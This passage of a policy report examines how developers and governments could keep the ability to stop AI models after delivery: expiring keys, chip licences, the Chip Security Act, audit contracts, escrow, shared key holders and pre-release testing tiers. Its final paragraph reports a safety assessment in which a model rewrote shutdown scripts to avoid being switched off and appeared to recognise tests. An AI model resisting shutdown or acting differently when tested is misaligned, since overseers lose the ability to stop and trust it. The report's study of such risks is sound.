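A block's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, and the next licence has to match a new random number. An owner therefore cannot stockpile licences for use after a restart, which closes a gap in the firmware design. But a power cut at an isolated hospital would disable all its chips until someone had carried thousands of requests out of the building and brought the licences back. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not stop the chips at once, but these would not help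 after a restart, so such a site would need very reliable backup power.

### Choosing how long a licence lasts

A longer licence delays a shutdown but protects the buyer better against an outage. In the table's example, a customer renews every day until something blocks renewals for ten days, and each day without the model costs $2 million.

| Licence length | Longest use after a refusal | Days lost in a ten-day interruption | Cost of the interruption |
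|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 0 | $0 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3 | $6 million |
| 1 day | 1 day | 9 | $18 million |

A 30-day licence renewed daily would also have carried a customer through the June 2026 cutoff, which lasted 19 days for Fable 5, with 11 days left when the government lifted its order. Licences of this length protect buyers from short, hasty shutdowns, which seem the most likely kind to happen again, but still end a model's use if the issuer keeps refusing to renew them.

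A 30-day key can take up to a month to stop a copy, which is slow for a safety measure but far better than never stopping it. In the earlier illustration of a recall, 10 per cent of copies belonged to owners who would never replace them, and 12.5 per cent of all copies were still running after 90 days. If that 10 per cent had needed 30-day keys, only 2.5 per cent of all copies would still have been running at that point. A developer could also set shorter licences for more dangerous models. A dosing assistant could reasonably have 30 days or more, while a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers might need a licence of only a day or two.

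### What exists and what needs new chips

Ansari sorts the 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Export controls, physical inspections and cloud companies' control over accounts exist now. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Others are plausible but have no working prototype, so they need research and development (R&D) first. The table gives these ratings for the designs above.

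| Design | What happens when the permission expires | Hardware it needs | Readiness, by Ansari's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights with an expiring key | One model stops | Chips with attestation, which are on sale | Near-term; needs R&D to resist a hostile state |
| Firmware licence | The chip stops | Existing chips with the right security features | Near-term; needs R&D to resist a hostile state |
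| RAND's licence | The chip slows to 1 per cent | Probably new chips | Needs R&D |
| Flexible guarantees | Depends on the rules | A guard processor and a sealed enclosure | Needs R&D |
| Embedded off-switches | The chip stops | New chips | Needs R&D |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters and licences built into chips, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the companies had started in April 2026, when Ansari's survey appeared, enough chips would be in use between late 2031 and spring 2034. Chip licences therefore cannot replace remote shutdown for the models that developers are selling now, or probably for several generations after them. Encrypted weights could replace it much sooner if developers insisted on keys that expire.

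### Tampering, older chips and rival suppliers

No chip can resist every attack by someone who has it in a laboratory. Ansari argues that the protection only needs to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminal groups, and leave evidence that inspectors can find if a government tampers with its own chips. Even a state could hardly afford to modify thousands of chips one at a time.

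This is a good argument when the aim is to prevent large training runs, but a weaker one when the aim is to stop a model that a customer already has. Petrie's embedded off-switches are meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, but Mistral Large 4 runs on eight. A state that wanted to keep one copy of a model might need to defeat the locks on only a handful of chips, and evidence of tampering is little use if the state never admits inspectors.

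People could also avoid the licence requirement by using older chips that were made without it. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports an estimate that more than 1 million deliberately downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. Even if each copy of a large model needed 32 of these weaker chips, 1 million could run about 31,000 copies. If the world's computing power doubled every year and all new chips needed licences, unlicensed chips would provide only 6 per cent of that power after four years, but their number would fall only as they wore out.

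Buyers could also turn to chips from suppliers that do not require licences. Governments could impose a licensing system only because few companies can make the most advanced chips. Ansari reports that some experts put China's chip manufacturing generations behind, while others describe Chinese chips that approach recent Western designs. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's own development. A compulsory off-switch could well have the same effect.

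Older and rival chips are much less of a problem for encrypted weights. If a chip cannot produce a trustworthy report, the key service doesn't send it a key, so the model can't run on it. A developer can set that rule without new laws or the agreement of every chipmaker. Neither encryption nor chip licences can reliably stop an open-weight model, because users can run it on any suitable chip.

### Chip security in Congress

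American lawmakers have become interested in controlling chips after sale, mainly because of smuggling to China. The most relevant proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *Chip Security Act*, exporters of advanced chips would have 180 days to add a way of verifying the chips' location. The Commerce and Defense departments would spend a year studying further measures, including protection against tampering and ways to check what a chip is doing, and Commerce could later require some of them. Chipmakers would also have to report possible diversion to banned buyers, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner editorial supporting the bill.

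The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July news report republished by Senator Banks's office, listed it among three chip bills that senators planned to add to the annual defence bill. The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

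Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed and that congressional leaders expected to release the defence package within days. The measures are therefore close to becoming law. According to the Office of Senator Warner (2026), senators had separately passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May, which would reward people who report smuggling but would not change the chips.

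None of this would give the United States an off-switch. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the law as requiring features that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group concludes that the bill forbids such features, but the quoted words mean only that the bill does not require them. A chipmaker could still add a licence voluntarily or under another law.

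Location checks would not work everywhere either. In the strictest version, a chip responds to a signal from a server in a known place, and the delay shows roughly how far away the chip can be. An air-gapped chip can't respond, a conflict that O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question. The bill would also accept inspections and written assurances from companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), and these could cover isolated sites.

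### Nvidia's position and China's reaction

Nvidia's stated position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware", but it has been more flexible about tracking. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's staff responded to the bill's technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the same requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said Nvidia never put its view in writing, and the company did not confirm his account.

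Pressure on Nvidia grew in the autumn. In late November, it announced a new national security team and a chief compliance officer who will report to both the board and the chief executive, according to Yildirim's *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings* (2026). Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia also plans to make tracking compulsory for some foreign customers. On 3 December, senators from both parties questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggled chips and sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. The full exchange is in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

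China has treated even discussion of such features as a threat. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, citing American calls to track chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The suspicion alone gives Chinese buyers a reason to prefer domestic chips, so Nvidia has a commercial reason to reject kill switches, whatever it thinks of them as a safety measure.

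Nvidia also has a good security argument. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that compulsory location checks could make chips easier to attack. The concern is stronger for an off-switch. Criminals who stole the issuer's signing key could create unlimited licences, and if they destroyed every copy, the chips that relied on it would stop permanently. Petrie proposes storing backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. These precautions reduce the danger, but a hospital might still reasonably prefer a chip that no outsider could disable.

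### Would buyers accept a switch in the hardware?

The political objection is that a buyer who refuses an off-switch in the model will also refuse one in the chip. Ansari considers this the main obstacle to disabling chips remotely, because many countries would not accept one state holding that power. Petrie and colleagues also expect complaints about sovereignty, even if several governments agreed on the rules.

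For a buyer who fears being cut off by the US government, a chip licence is worse than a hosted model. In June, European companies that lost Fable 5 could switch to another model. If they had bought their own machines with American chips whose licences expire, a US order to the chipmaker could eventually have stopped those machines, including any that ran Mistral's models.

But an expiring key to one model is much easier to accept than an expiring chip licence, so the objection doesn't apply equally to both. A bank could run a leading American model under a 30-day key and keep an open-weight model on the same chips as a fallback. If the developer refused to renew the key, the bank would have up to a month to prepare and could then continue with the weaker model. If the chip licence expired instead, the bank would lose both models.

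Whether buyers accept an off switch also depends on their alternatives. A developer that would never hand over its best weights permanently might deliver them encrypted, with a key that expires. The buyer would then choose between a leading model with an off switch and a much weaker one without. Many banks and hospitals would probably accept the switch, especially since most of what they want does not require a model that nobody can shut down.

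Chip licences could also attract some buyers. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests they might let chipmakers sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. A government with no other way to buy advanced American chips might prefer a licensed chip to none. One that can already buy ordinary chips has no reason to accept a licence unless the law requires it or the price is much lower.

The objection is strongest for armed forces and intelligence agencies. They fear being cut off in a war, when a 30-day key might run out before the fighting ended, and they have the laboratories and the secrecy to attack the hardware. A developer that still wants to sell to them could offer encrypted weights with a permanent key, which would protect the weights but leave the developer no way to stop the model. It should offer such a key only for a model it would be willing to leave running after discovering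 a serious fault.

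## Contracts that exchange audit rights for guaranteed access

A buyer that refuses an off switch in the model or the chip might still accept inspections. The developer would give up the right to withdraw the model at will. In return, the buyer would give the developer or a third party the right to audit its use of the model, and would take on duties such as installing safety updates on time.

Where the model runs determines which side has to trust the other. If the developer hosts it, the developer can cut off the promised access at any moment, and the buyer can only sue. The developer has to trust a buyer who holds the weights and a permanent key, because it may never find out if the buyer breaks its promises.

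### What the buyer would promise

Companies that license models for customers' own machines already claim audit rights, mainly to protect their income. Mistral AI may inspect an on-premises customer once a year on ten business days' notice, and the customer must give access to its premises and computer systems (Mistral AI, 2026). If the inspection reveals unauthorised use, Mistral can charge the unpaid fees or order the customer to destroy the extra copies. Cohere's *Client License Agreement*, for customers who buy through a reseller, requires ten days' notice and limits inspections to business hours. Both companies keep their audit rights for a year after the contract ends.

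An inspector looking for unpaid use can easily miss dangerous use. Mistral's usage policy does not cover models that customers host themselves, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. The on-premises terms do apply the policy to models that generate audio, and a customer's main contract may set other limits. A safety audit would have to check whether the screening software ran at the agreed settings, whether anyone had altered the weights, and what the flagged requests were for. A defence ministry would be very unlikely to show a foreign company all of that. It might let security-cleared inspectors from its own country do the audit and tell the developer only whether the ministry had passed.

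European banks have similar contracts, except that the customer holds the audit rights. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires a bank's contracts for critical computing services to let the bank and its regulator inspect the supplier, and to provide a transition period when the service ends. The regulator's separate right to inspect is worth copying in AI contracts, because a developer may prefer to overlook a breach by a large customer.

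The buyer would also have to keep logs for longer than the gap between audits. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum would leave an annual auditor with only half the year's logs, so the contract should require at least 13 months.

Mistral's terms require customers to immediately report any suspected leak of a model or its weights, and to say when it happened and what they are doing about it. A safety contract would extend this duty to serious harm from a model's answers and to jailbreaks the customer discovers.

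Google's 30-day update deadline for air-gapped customers is a reasonable starting point. A contract could shorten it to seven days for updates that fix a jailbreak people are already exploiting. Customers need to test updates, so the contract could also let them postpone any that fail, provided they restrict the model in the meantime.

Limits on copying and retraining vary most between licences. Cohere forbids customers to modify its models, pass them on or use their answers to train competing ones. Open-weight licences are much looser. One from Mistral AI excludes companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, and Meta's terms for its Llama models, which Microsoft's *Model specific terms* reproduce, require special permission for products with more than 700 million monthly users. These limits protect the developer's business, but neither would exclude a small criminal group. Many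 sovereign buyers want to retrain a model on their own data, so a developer that banned all retraining would probably lose the sale. A contract could allow retraining but require the buyer to repeat the safety tests before using the retrained model.

The last duty is to suspend the model in certain cases. Cohere may suspend a customer if it decides the customer has broken the rules on use, and may end the contract if the customer does not correct a serious breach within 14 days. The customer then has five days to delete the software. Buyers who fear arbitrary withdrawal will want the contract to list the triggers. Suitable ones would be confirmed theft of the weights, a severe jailbreak with no patch, a fault that is injuring people, and refusal to admit an inspector. On an isolated machine, the customer must suspend the model itself unless the software includes a lock. Cohere reserves the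 right to build in measures "designed to verify or prevent unauthorized or illegal use", so a contract can at least permit a lock.

### What enforces these duties after delivery

Once the buyer has a usable copy, the developer can seek damages, stop sending updates or refuse to sell the next version. A government can also attach conditions to an export licence.

| Buyer's duty | Main sanction after delivery | Why it may fail |
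|---|---|---|
| Admit auditors | Loss of future versions | The buyer may already have what it needs |
| Keep logs | Damages, or treating missing logs as a breach | Nobody can show what the missing logs contained |
| Report incidents | Loss of future versions | The developer does not know what the buyer left out |
| Install safety updates | Loss of support | The buyer keeps running an even older model |
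| Limit copying | Damages; export penalties if a copy goes abroad | The copy still exists |
| Limit retraining | Damages; loss of future versions | Only an inspection is likely to reveal it |
| Suspend on a trigger | A court order | The buyer can ignore it or delay |

A developer can easily withhold updates. According to Cohere's *Private Deployment* guide, customers need a licence key to download its models, so the company can presumably block new downloads by cancelling the key. But withholding updates is a poor penalty for a customer that skips safety updates. Cohere's licence does not require resellers to support customers who are more than two updates behind, which gives careful customers a reason to keep up but leaves careless ones without help.

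Losing the next version is a much stronger threat than paying the unpaid fees. Suppose that breaking the contract is worth $5 million to a buyer, and that audits catch half of all breaches. If the only penalty is $1 million in unpaid fees, the expected cost is $0.5 million and the breach is profitable. If the buyer would also lose a new version it values at $20 million, the expected cost rises to $10.5 million. The threat fails against a buyer that wants the model for a single operation or already plans to change supplier.

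Audits also find breaches late. With one audit a year, a breach that begins on a random day continues for six months on average before the next inspection. If each inspection has only a 50 per cent chance of finding it, the average delay before detection is 18 months. Ten days' notice gives a dishonest customer time to delete evidence. Audits are therefore best at finding lasting neglect, such as missing logs or skipped updates. They can do little about one stolen copy or one week of misuse, because the harm has already happened by the time of the inspection.

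Export-licence conditions could be stricter. According to CEPA's *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means*, American approval for chip sales to Europe might require periodic inspections, reports, and a rule that the chips stay at authorised sites. The Commerce Department could impose similar conditions on model weights, though it would first have to require a licence for exporting them. A company that broke the conditions could lose access to American chips as well as models. But American rules let the government revoke a licence "in whole or in part, without notice" (Chavez 2026, *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*), so the most effective way to enforce the buyer's duties depends on the same power the buyer wanted protection from.

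### Suing a government

Two American cases show how little a software supplier may recover when a government breaks a licence. In 2012, the US Navy agreed to limit a Bitmanagement graphics program to 20 users at a time and to enforce the limit with tracking software. It then made the program available on more than 429,000 computers, and the tracking software did not work. Crowell & Moring's *Stopped in its Tracks* (2021) reports that the Navy had paid for 119 copies.

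Bitmanagement sued in 2016 and eventually sought $85.9 million. In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025), the Federal Circuit upheld an award of $154,400, or about 36 cents a copy. The award was low because the parties' earlier licence had charged for simultaneous users and few people had opened the program. The case took more than eight years. The law also allows a copyright owner to claim only money from the US government, so a developer could not use copyright to make an agency switch a model off.

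The second case is closer to an isolated AI deployment. In 2013 the Defense Department licensed a program from a company called 4DD and disabled the program's copy-detection tools for security reasons, which left the government to monitor its own copying. *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the department's main contractor then made thousands of unauthorised copies. While the two sides were negotiating over payment, an official ordered the deletion of every copy in the government's possession.

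A court fined the government about $1.1 million for destroying evidence and awarded 4DD $12.7 million of the $5 billion it had sought. In July 2026, the appeals court told the lower court to recalculate the damages, which may raise them. It also ruled out extra damages for deliberate infringement by the government.

Both disputes were about unpaid licences. A developer suing over safety could recover less, because damages normally compensate the supplier for its own loss, and the harm from a misused model falls mostly on other people. The contract could fix a large sum in advance for each breach, but a ministry with a big budget may pay it and keep breaching the contract.

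Foreign governments are even harder to sue. Many countries' courts will hear a commercial claim against another state, but they generally won't let the winner seize that state's military property. Arbitration offers neutral arbitrators and awards that courts in most countries recognise, but the same limit on seizing property applies when the winner tries to collect. A government can also classify the records an auditor needs, or change its own law so that the contract no longer binds it. The contractual duties still have some value, because most governments want to keep buying and would rather not be known for cheating. But a developer should not count on a court to stop a model running on a government's own premises.

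### What the developer would promise

Customers currently get few promises in return. Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026), a law firm's article written three days after the June order, explains that most suppliers' standard terms put the whole risk of a government order on the customer. The terms often treat such an order as an event beyond the supplier's control, so the supplier owes no service but the customer usually has to keep paying. Many suppliers can also end the contract without cause.

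Large customers can negotiate better terms. Bristows suggests proper notice, a duty to restore the service quickly, a right to leave without penalty, and lower fees when the customer has to fall back on a weaker model. A contract that rules out arbitrary withdrawal should also list every permitted ground for withdrawal and allow an appeal. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the US procurement clause the General Services Administration revised in June already gives suppliers written notice and a chance to correct certain breaches before termination. Buyers could reasonably ask for the same protections from AI suppliers.

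Appeals should work differently in ordinary disputes and emergencies. If the developer alleges a late report or an unpaid bill, it could give 30 days' notice before shutting the model down, and the model would keep running during the appeal. If the developer finds that the model is helping people build weapons, it must be able to shut it down at once. The emergency shutdown could lapse after 14 days unless an independent reviewer confirmed the danger. The developer might therefore have to restart a model it still distrusted, so the reviewer would need technical expertise and access to the evidence.

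A promise to provide a fallback model is the easiest for a developer to keep. The developer agrees to have an older model ready, and the customer tests its software on that model beforehand. The older model must not share the fault that led to the newer one's shutdown. A shutdown order covering all the developer's models would stop both, so a critical service also needs a fallback from another developer.

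Buyers get a stronger guarantee if the developer puts the model's weights in escrow. The developer deposits a copy with a trusted third party, which releases it to the buyer if, for example, the developer goes bankrupt or stops the service without a permitted reason. Suppliers of ordinary software already make such deposits. Microsoft has promised to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland, and Chavez says European partners could use it if the company had to suspend its service.

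Escrow creates a safety problem because the developer can no longer withdraw the model once the weights are released, and the release comes when the two sides are in dispute. If the developer withdrew the model because it is dangerous, the release defeats the recall. The contract should bar release after a withdrawal for a confirmed safety fault, and in other cases require an interruption of, say, 60 days first. The June order would not have triggered such a clause, since Fable 5 came back after 19 days. The escrow agent could also release the weights to a cloud company in the buyer's country instead of to the buyer, so that the company could still stop the model.

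The US government might also try to prevent the release. An American court could not physically seize files deposited in Switzerland, but an escrow agent with business in the United States could face penalties for handing them over. Escrow works best against bankruptcy or a commercial dispute, and less well against the government order that most worries European buyers.

### Guarantees that only governments can give

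No contract between a developer and a customer can override a US sanctions or export-control order. Chavez argues that only the US government can limit these powers, and proposes rules for doing so. The government could cut off an ally only for reasons such as evading sanctions, stealing weights or passing technology to banned users. It would normally give notice and time to fix the problem, and would try lesser measures first. AI that hospitals and other essential public services rely on would keep running even during a full cutoff. Only partners that met their own security commitments would get this protection, so the buyer's duties would be part of an agreement between governments.

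G7 leaders looked for something similar within days of the June order. At their summit in Évian, they discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban on foreign users, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* adds that the talks involved Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, and that a partner could be a country or a company. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported that French President Emmanuel Macron also discussed options with Amodei. The leaders' joint statement promised closer coordination on AI but, judging by iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, the scheme was still under discussion.

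Two weeks later, the government lifted the controls, which removed the immediate need for an exemption. The European Commission was then still negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos 5 and using a cybersecurity version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). In September, the EU's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5, three months after the first selected partners (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026)). The access was useful to that one agency, but it came with no published promise that it would last.

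The phrase "trusted partner" now also refers to organizations that get early access to new models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that a June executive order provides for the US government to preview new models before other trusted partners do. The White House agreed a voluntary framework for this with leading AI companies in August but decided not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) notes that the list of partners with early access is secret too. A hospital or ministry can't plan around a status it can't look up, and early access to new models does not protect it from losing a model it already uses.

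Chip agreements show how uneven such bargains can be. Under the 2025 framework between the United States and the EU, Europe promises to align its security safeguards with American requirements, while the United States promises only to "endeavor to facilitate" exports. CNAS (2025) observed that the framework does not guarantee supply, and that President Trump threatened to restrict chip exports to Europe in the same week. The United Arab Emirates got a somewhat stronger promise. It accepted security standards, audits and joint oversight, and American officials called their promise of continued chip supply "ironclad". This is the closest existing example of governments trading inspection for access, though the promise is not a law.

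In October, Reiners proposed that Washington reassure Europeans by guaranteeing access to American AI. Chavez suggests starting with the American AI Exports Program, which GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes as an effort to catalogue complete AI packages from US-led groups. Washington could write its own limits into each sale and later put them into law. There is no public sign yet that it has accepted either proposal.

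Chavez calls the underlying problem "permanent power, temporary restraint". Congress has made the power to cut off access permanent, but a president can cancel a promise not to use it. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, and in 2007 it made its promise not to resume much harder to break by committing to build future satellites without the ability to do so. An AI developer that followed this method would have to give up remote shutdown altogether. Losing control of the GPS signal did little harm, because a positioning signal does not become dangerous when someone discovers a new use for it. An AI model can, so the promise that buyers would find most convincing would also do the most damage to safety.

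### Three key holders

Three governments deciding by majority make fewer mistakes than one acting alone, as the earlier illustration showed, but only under certain conditions. Suppose that three holders each have a key to withdraw a model, and that each agrees to a wrongful withdrawal 10 per cent of the time and to a justified one 90 per cent. If they judge independently and any two can withdraw the model, the chance of a wrongful withdrawal is

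3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

The chance of a justified one is

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972.

These figures change a great deal if the holders have to be unanimous or do not judge independently.

| Arrangement | Wrongful withdrawal | Justified withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 90% |
| Any two of three, all independent | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| All three must agree, all independent | 0.1% | 72.9% |
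| Any two of three, but two always vote together | 10% | 90% |
| Any two of three, but one always votes to withdraw | 19% | 99% |
| Any two of three, but one always refuses | 1% | 81% |

Requiring all three key holders to agree almost eliminates wrongful withdrawal, but a dangerous model then stays in use more than a quarter of the time. If two votes are enough and two holders always vote together, the third holder's vote has no effect. This would happen if the developer and its home government each had a key, because the government could order the developer to vote the same way. A holder that always votes to withdraw the model makes wrongful withdrawal nearly twice as likely as it would be with a single holder.

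A sensible division would give one key to the American side, one to the buyer's government, and one to an institution in a country that both trust. The buyer's government may well always refuse to use its key, particularly if it is the one misusing the model. The other two holders can still stop the model, but only if they both agree.

Expiring permissions could put this into practice. The machine would accept a renewal only if two of the three holders had signed it, so two refusals would stop the model when its current permission ran out. The model would also stop if two holders were unreachable, which is a reason to avoid very short permissions. The same hardware could instead accept a renewal with one signature, so that all three holders would have to refuse before the model stopped.

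The keys would not protect a model that the developer hosts in the United States, because the US government can order the developer to turn off its servers regardless of how the key holders vote. The model would have to run on the buyer's premises or in a data centre that the US government cannot control. The US government would also have to allow the delivery, knowing that it could no longer stop the model on its own, and it has shown little interest in allowing this.

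### Whether guarantees would keep buyers on revocable systems

A guarantee can be worth having even if a government might break it. Take the earlier example of a company that loses $2 million for each day without its model, and would pay $8.8 million a year to use its own open-weight model for everything. A six-month cutoff would cost it about $364 million. Staying with the hosted model is cheaper if the yearly chance of such a cutoff is below

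8.8 ÷ 364 = 2.4 per cent.

If the company puts the chance of a cutoff at 5 per cent, a guarantee has to remove only about half of that risk for the company to stay on the hosted service. A public promise could plausibly do that, since breaking it would embarrass the government and warn every other customer. Notice periods and a tested fallback would also reduce the company's losses from a cutoff.

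For a defence ministry, each lost day might do ten times as much harm. The acceptable chance then falls to 0.24 per cent a year, and the guarantee would have to remove 95 per cent of the risk. A foreign government's promise is unlikely to be that convincing, especially in a war where the two countries might disagree. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* warns that governments can withdraw licences and put pressure on companies, which leaves a dependent country with mainly formal sovereignty.

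Many governments will probably both use American technology and build alternatives to it. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at Cohere, told Axios that governments were deciding to work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells alternatives to American models, so Bhadelia has an interest in saying this, but the claim fits the EU's decision to join Pax Silica while funding its own industry.

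Guarantees of access could keep most companies and many public services on systems that a developer can still stop, and the United States would give up little by offering them. Audit duties for these customers should be light, because the developer can already monitor a hosted model and end the service. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would mostly still want their own permanent copy of the model. A developer selling to them should insist on the strictest audit duties it can get, but price and approve the sale as though the buyer might ignore them all.

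## Testing and safeguards before the weights are handed over

A developer that may be unable to enforce anything after delivery has to find a model's dangers beforehand. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, had already been released when people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* uses the case as a warning because copies kept circulating after the model was withdrawn.

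### Why delivery needs a higher standard than hosting

Suppose that a model has a fault that does $1 million of harm a day. If the developer hosts the model and recalls it after ten days, the harm comes to $10 million. If customers hold their own copies and use them for two years, it comes to $730 million, or 73 times as much. A developer willing to host the model with a 5 per cent chance of such a fault should, for the same expected harm, deliver it only if the chance is below

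5 per cent ÷ 73 = 0.07 per cent.

Tests can hardly show with high confidence that a safeguard will hold for years against people trying to break it. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is somewhat easier, and if the model lacks it, whether the safeguards hold matters much less. Rules for handing over weights should therefore depend mainly on what the model could do without safeguards.

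The table outlines such a rule. Outside testers would remove the model's safeguards, then measure separately for each kind of danger how much the model adds to what people can already do with downloadable models. The decision would depend on the worst result.

| What the model adds without its safeguards | Hosted service | Encrypted copy with an expiring key | Permanent or downloadable copy |
|---|---|---|---|
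| Nothing beyond existing downloadable models | Yes | Yes | Yes, after a short hosted period |
| Substantial help with serious crimes | Yes, with monitoring | For vetted customers | Only after defenders have had months to prepare |
| Help with mass-casualty weapons or crippling attacks on vital services | Only with very strong safeguards | No | No |

An encrypted copy with a permanent key falls between the last two columns. The customer can't easily retrain it, so its safeguards should last longer than those of a downloadable model, but the developer still can't take it back.

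### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a 12-page policy that comes close to this kind of rule. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that a model approved for DeepSeek's hosted service will need separate approval before the company publishes its weights. DeepSeek will compare each model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

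A model in the lowest tier, L1, is weaker than the best open-weight model in the area concerned, and DeepSeek can publish it under standard procedures. An L2 model matches or beats the best open-weight model but trails the leading closed models. It needs a study of how close it comes to the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, a test without guardrails, and approval from an ethics committee. DeepSeek must also consider releasing it in stages. An L3 model matches or beats the leading closed models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that an L3 model's weights stay private unless there is documented evidence that the model is far enough below the red lines.

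Under the policy, DeepSeek's staff should also prefer safeguards that still work after release, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. This is the right priority for weights that nobody can recall. But the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and it has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models. Its committee has at least seven members from its own management and teams, and outside experts are invited when necessary. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will keep such voluntary commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

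Another weakness of the tiers is that they depend on what other developers have already published. If a careless developer published a model that was very good at designing weapons, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would drop into L1. DeepSeek could still refuse to publish it if it judged the remaining risk unacceptable, but the tier would no longer require the committee's approval. There is some logic in this, since a second such model adds less danger than the first. But it lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else, so a rule for weapons of mass destruction should also have a fixed ceiling.

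### What other developers and governments do

Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports the company as saying that it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" and that it had removed cyber-related material from the model's training. In Moonshot's published results from a test of exploiting real software flaws, K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent of the tasks, and a similar version trained with that material solved 90.5 per cent.

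Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. If DeepSeek's tiers depended on this test alone, the cuts would have moved K3.1 Pro from L2 to L1. A developer can thus meet a relative threshold with a fairly small reduction. K3.1 Pro is still far better at exploiting flaws than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which scored 33.3 per cent.

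Mistral left 23 days between the preview of Large 4 and the publication of its weights. It published the model's refusal rate on malicious cyber requests, but users can train refusals away, so the model's score for reproducing vulnerabilities is a better guide to what a criminal could do with it. The tighter safeguards Mistral plans will not affect copies that other people already hold.

Alibaba did not release the weights of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, although it had released those of earlier Qwen flagships (Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). A company may withhold weights to earn more from hosting as easily as to prevent misuse, so the decision is weak evidence of a safety rule.

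Governments have done less than developers. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to test them adversarially and reduce serious risks, but it sets no capability threshold above which developers must withhold the weights. American bills that could set such a threshold have not passed. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. The draft could affect open-weight models that are good at both, depending on how officials treat general models that also have many other skills.

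### Testing that assumes the safeguards are gone

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to test its V4 Pro model. DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and had no power to change the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the model with and without its guardrails, the filters that run on a host's servers and do not come with the weights. Without the guardrails, V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 per cent of relevant cases, compared with 12 per cent with them. The testers warn that the model often seemed to recognise standard tests of this kind, so these percentages may not match its behaviour in real use.

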